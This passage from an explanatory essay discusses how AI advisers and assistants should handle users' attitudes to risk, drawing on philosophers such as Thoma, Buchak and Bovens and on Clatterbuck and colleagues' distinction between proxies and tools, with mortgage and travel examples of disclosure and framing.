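Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a client can also complain about losing the chance of a good outcome. Assuming that this loss matters less than an equal loss of existing wealth is already risk-averse. Thoma notes that Buchak's original argument gives no reason to treat the two losses differently. In a later argument, Buchak compares the client's possible futures to different people and gives priority to the worst-off. But Thoma points out that this would seem to justify caution even for a client known to like risk, which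 goes further than Buchak's principle.

Caution can also be a poor default for someone who has only bad options. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that choosing a riskier option for another person is sometimes permissible even if its expected value is lower. In Thoma's summary, this applies when the gamble might lift the person to a minimally decent life. Suppose someone needs $10,000 for an operation and can have either a sure $6,000 or an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. The gamble's expected value is only $5,000, but it is the only option that could pay for the operation.

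### Should the adviser defer?

If an adviser knows a user's attitude to risk, the most natural view is that the adviser should follow it. Thoma distinguishes this from the view that advisers must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, and from the view that they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own.

The main arguments for deferring to a person's attitude to risk are that it helps determine which gambles are in their interest, and that respecting their autonomy means choosing as they would. Whether these arguments succeed depends partly on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose an adviser picks a risky treatment for a cautious patient, who is lucky and loses no years of life. If the patient was cautious only in order to live longer, they got everything they wanted. If they cared about avoiding the danger itself, the adviser deprived them of something they valued,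 even though the treatment went well.

Even people who see risk attitudes as strategies might defend deferring to a person's attitude on grounds of autonomy. Thoma replies that not every habit deserves deference. Someone who always picks the left of two identical lettuces has no grounds for complaint if a helper picks the one on the right. A person's attitude to risk may matter much more to them than that, but they may still want an adviser who doesn't share it. For example, a timid investor might deliberately hire a bolder adviser.

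People don't seem to follow a clear rule when they choose for others. A meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that what people chose for others was largely unrelated to what they predicted those others would choose. Depending on the situation, they chose more cautiously or more boldly for others than for themselves.

The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that decision-makers may reasonably be more cautious than the people they choose for, because they feel responsible if things go badly. Doctors already have some leeway of this kind, since they needn't order every test a nervous patient requests or perform every operation a bold one wants. The argument is weaker for a language model, which doesn't have to answer for the result as a doctor does, though its developer might.

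### Proxy or tool?

Clatterbuck and colleagues think that how far an assistant should defer to its user's attitude to risk depends on its role. A proxy represents its user, so it should act as the user would. For example, an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name represents them badly if it takes risks they would never take. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results. Its developer sets or narrowly limits its attitude to risk, and users choose between versions, much as employees choose from a short list of retirement funds.

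A proxy gives the user more control but needs reliable information about their attitude to risk, which is hard to get. A developer can test a tool in advance and publish the results. For travel assistants, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest reporting the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports for each level of caution, which would be far more informative than the word "cautious". But a few options won't suit everyone, and the developer chooses them.

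The researchers predict that matching users to ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each user's attitude from data alone, but they didn't test this. OpenAI funded the work and would benefit from guidance on how much control developers should keep.

A chatbot that only gives advice falls between the two roles. Because the user still makes the final choice, an imperfect match does less harm than it would in an assistant that trades or books automatically, but it is more important for the user to know which attitude shaped the advice.

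### Disclose, compare or ask again

For the household choosing a mortgage, a risk-neutral adviser could disclose its default by explaining that it recommends the variable rate because it is cheaper on average, and that a bad year would leave the household $7,000 after essentials. A cautious adviser should disclose that the fixed rate costs $1,000 a year more on average. Otherwise, the user may think the safe recommendation is the only sensible one.

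An adviser that follows the user's own attitude to risk has to ask about it, sometimes more than once. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an assistant could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether they still want decisions like this one. The answer would show whether the user had understood the risk. But if the assistant asks only after losses, most of its answers will come from people who are frightened, and its settings may become more cautious over time. Asking on a fixed schedule, or after gains as well, would reduce this problem. The assistant also has good reason to ask again when the user's life changes or when an answer conflicts with an earlier one.

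The adviser could also show what it would recommend under two or three risk attitudes. If the recommendations are the same, the user doesn't need to choose a setting. If they differ, the user can see that the advice depends on the risk attitude as well as the facts. This fits the view that a setting is a decision, because the user sees the consequences before choosing.

Showing alternatives also frames the choice, however. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that the order and range of a list can influence what people choose from it, and the adviser decides which attitudes to include and which to put in the middle. Labels such as "balanced" would add to the effect. In a well-known example from Sunstein and Thaler, which Infante and colleagues discuss, a cafeteria's customers tend to choose whatever food is most prominent. The manager has to put the food somewhere, so no arrangement is neutral.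 Showing only one recommendation isn't neutral either, since it gives that option all the prominence.

The model can limit the influence of the menu by asking about the trade-off directly, "Would you pay $1,000 a year on average to rule out a year with only $7,000 left?" This wording makes the fixed rate sound like insurance, so the model could also ask the reverse, "Would you risk a year with only $7,000 left to save $1,000 a year on average?" If the user's answers agree, the model can recommend a mortgage without interpreting "moderate". If they conflict, the user probably has no settled preference between the two mortgages, and the model can tell them that either is a reasonable choice.
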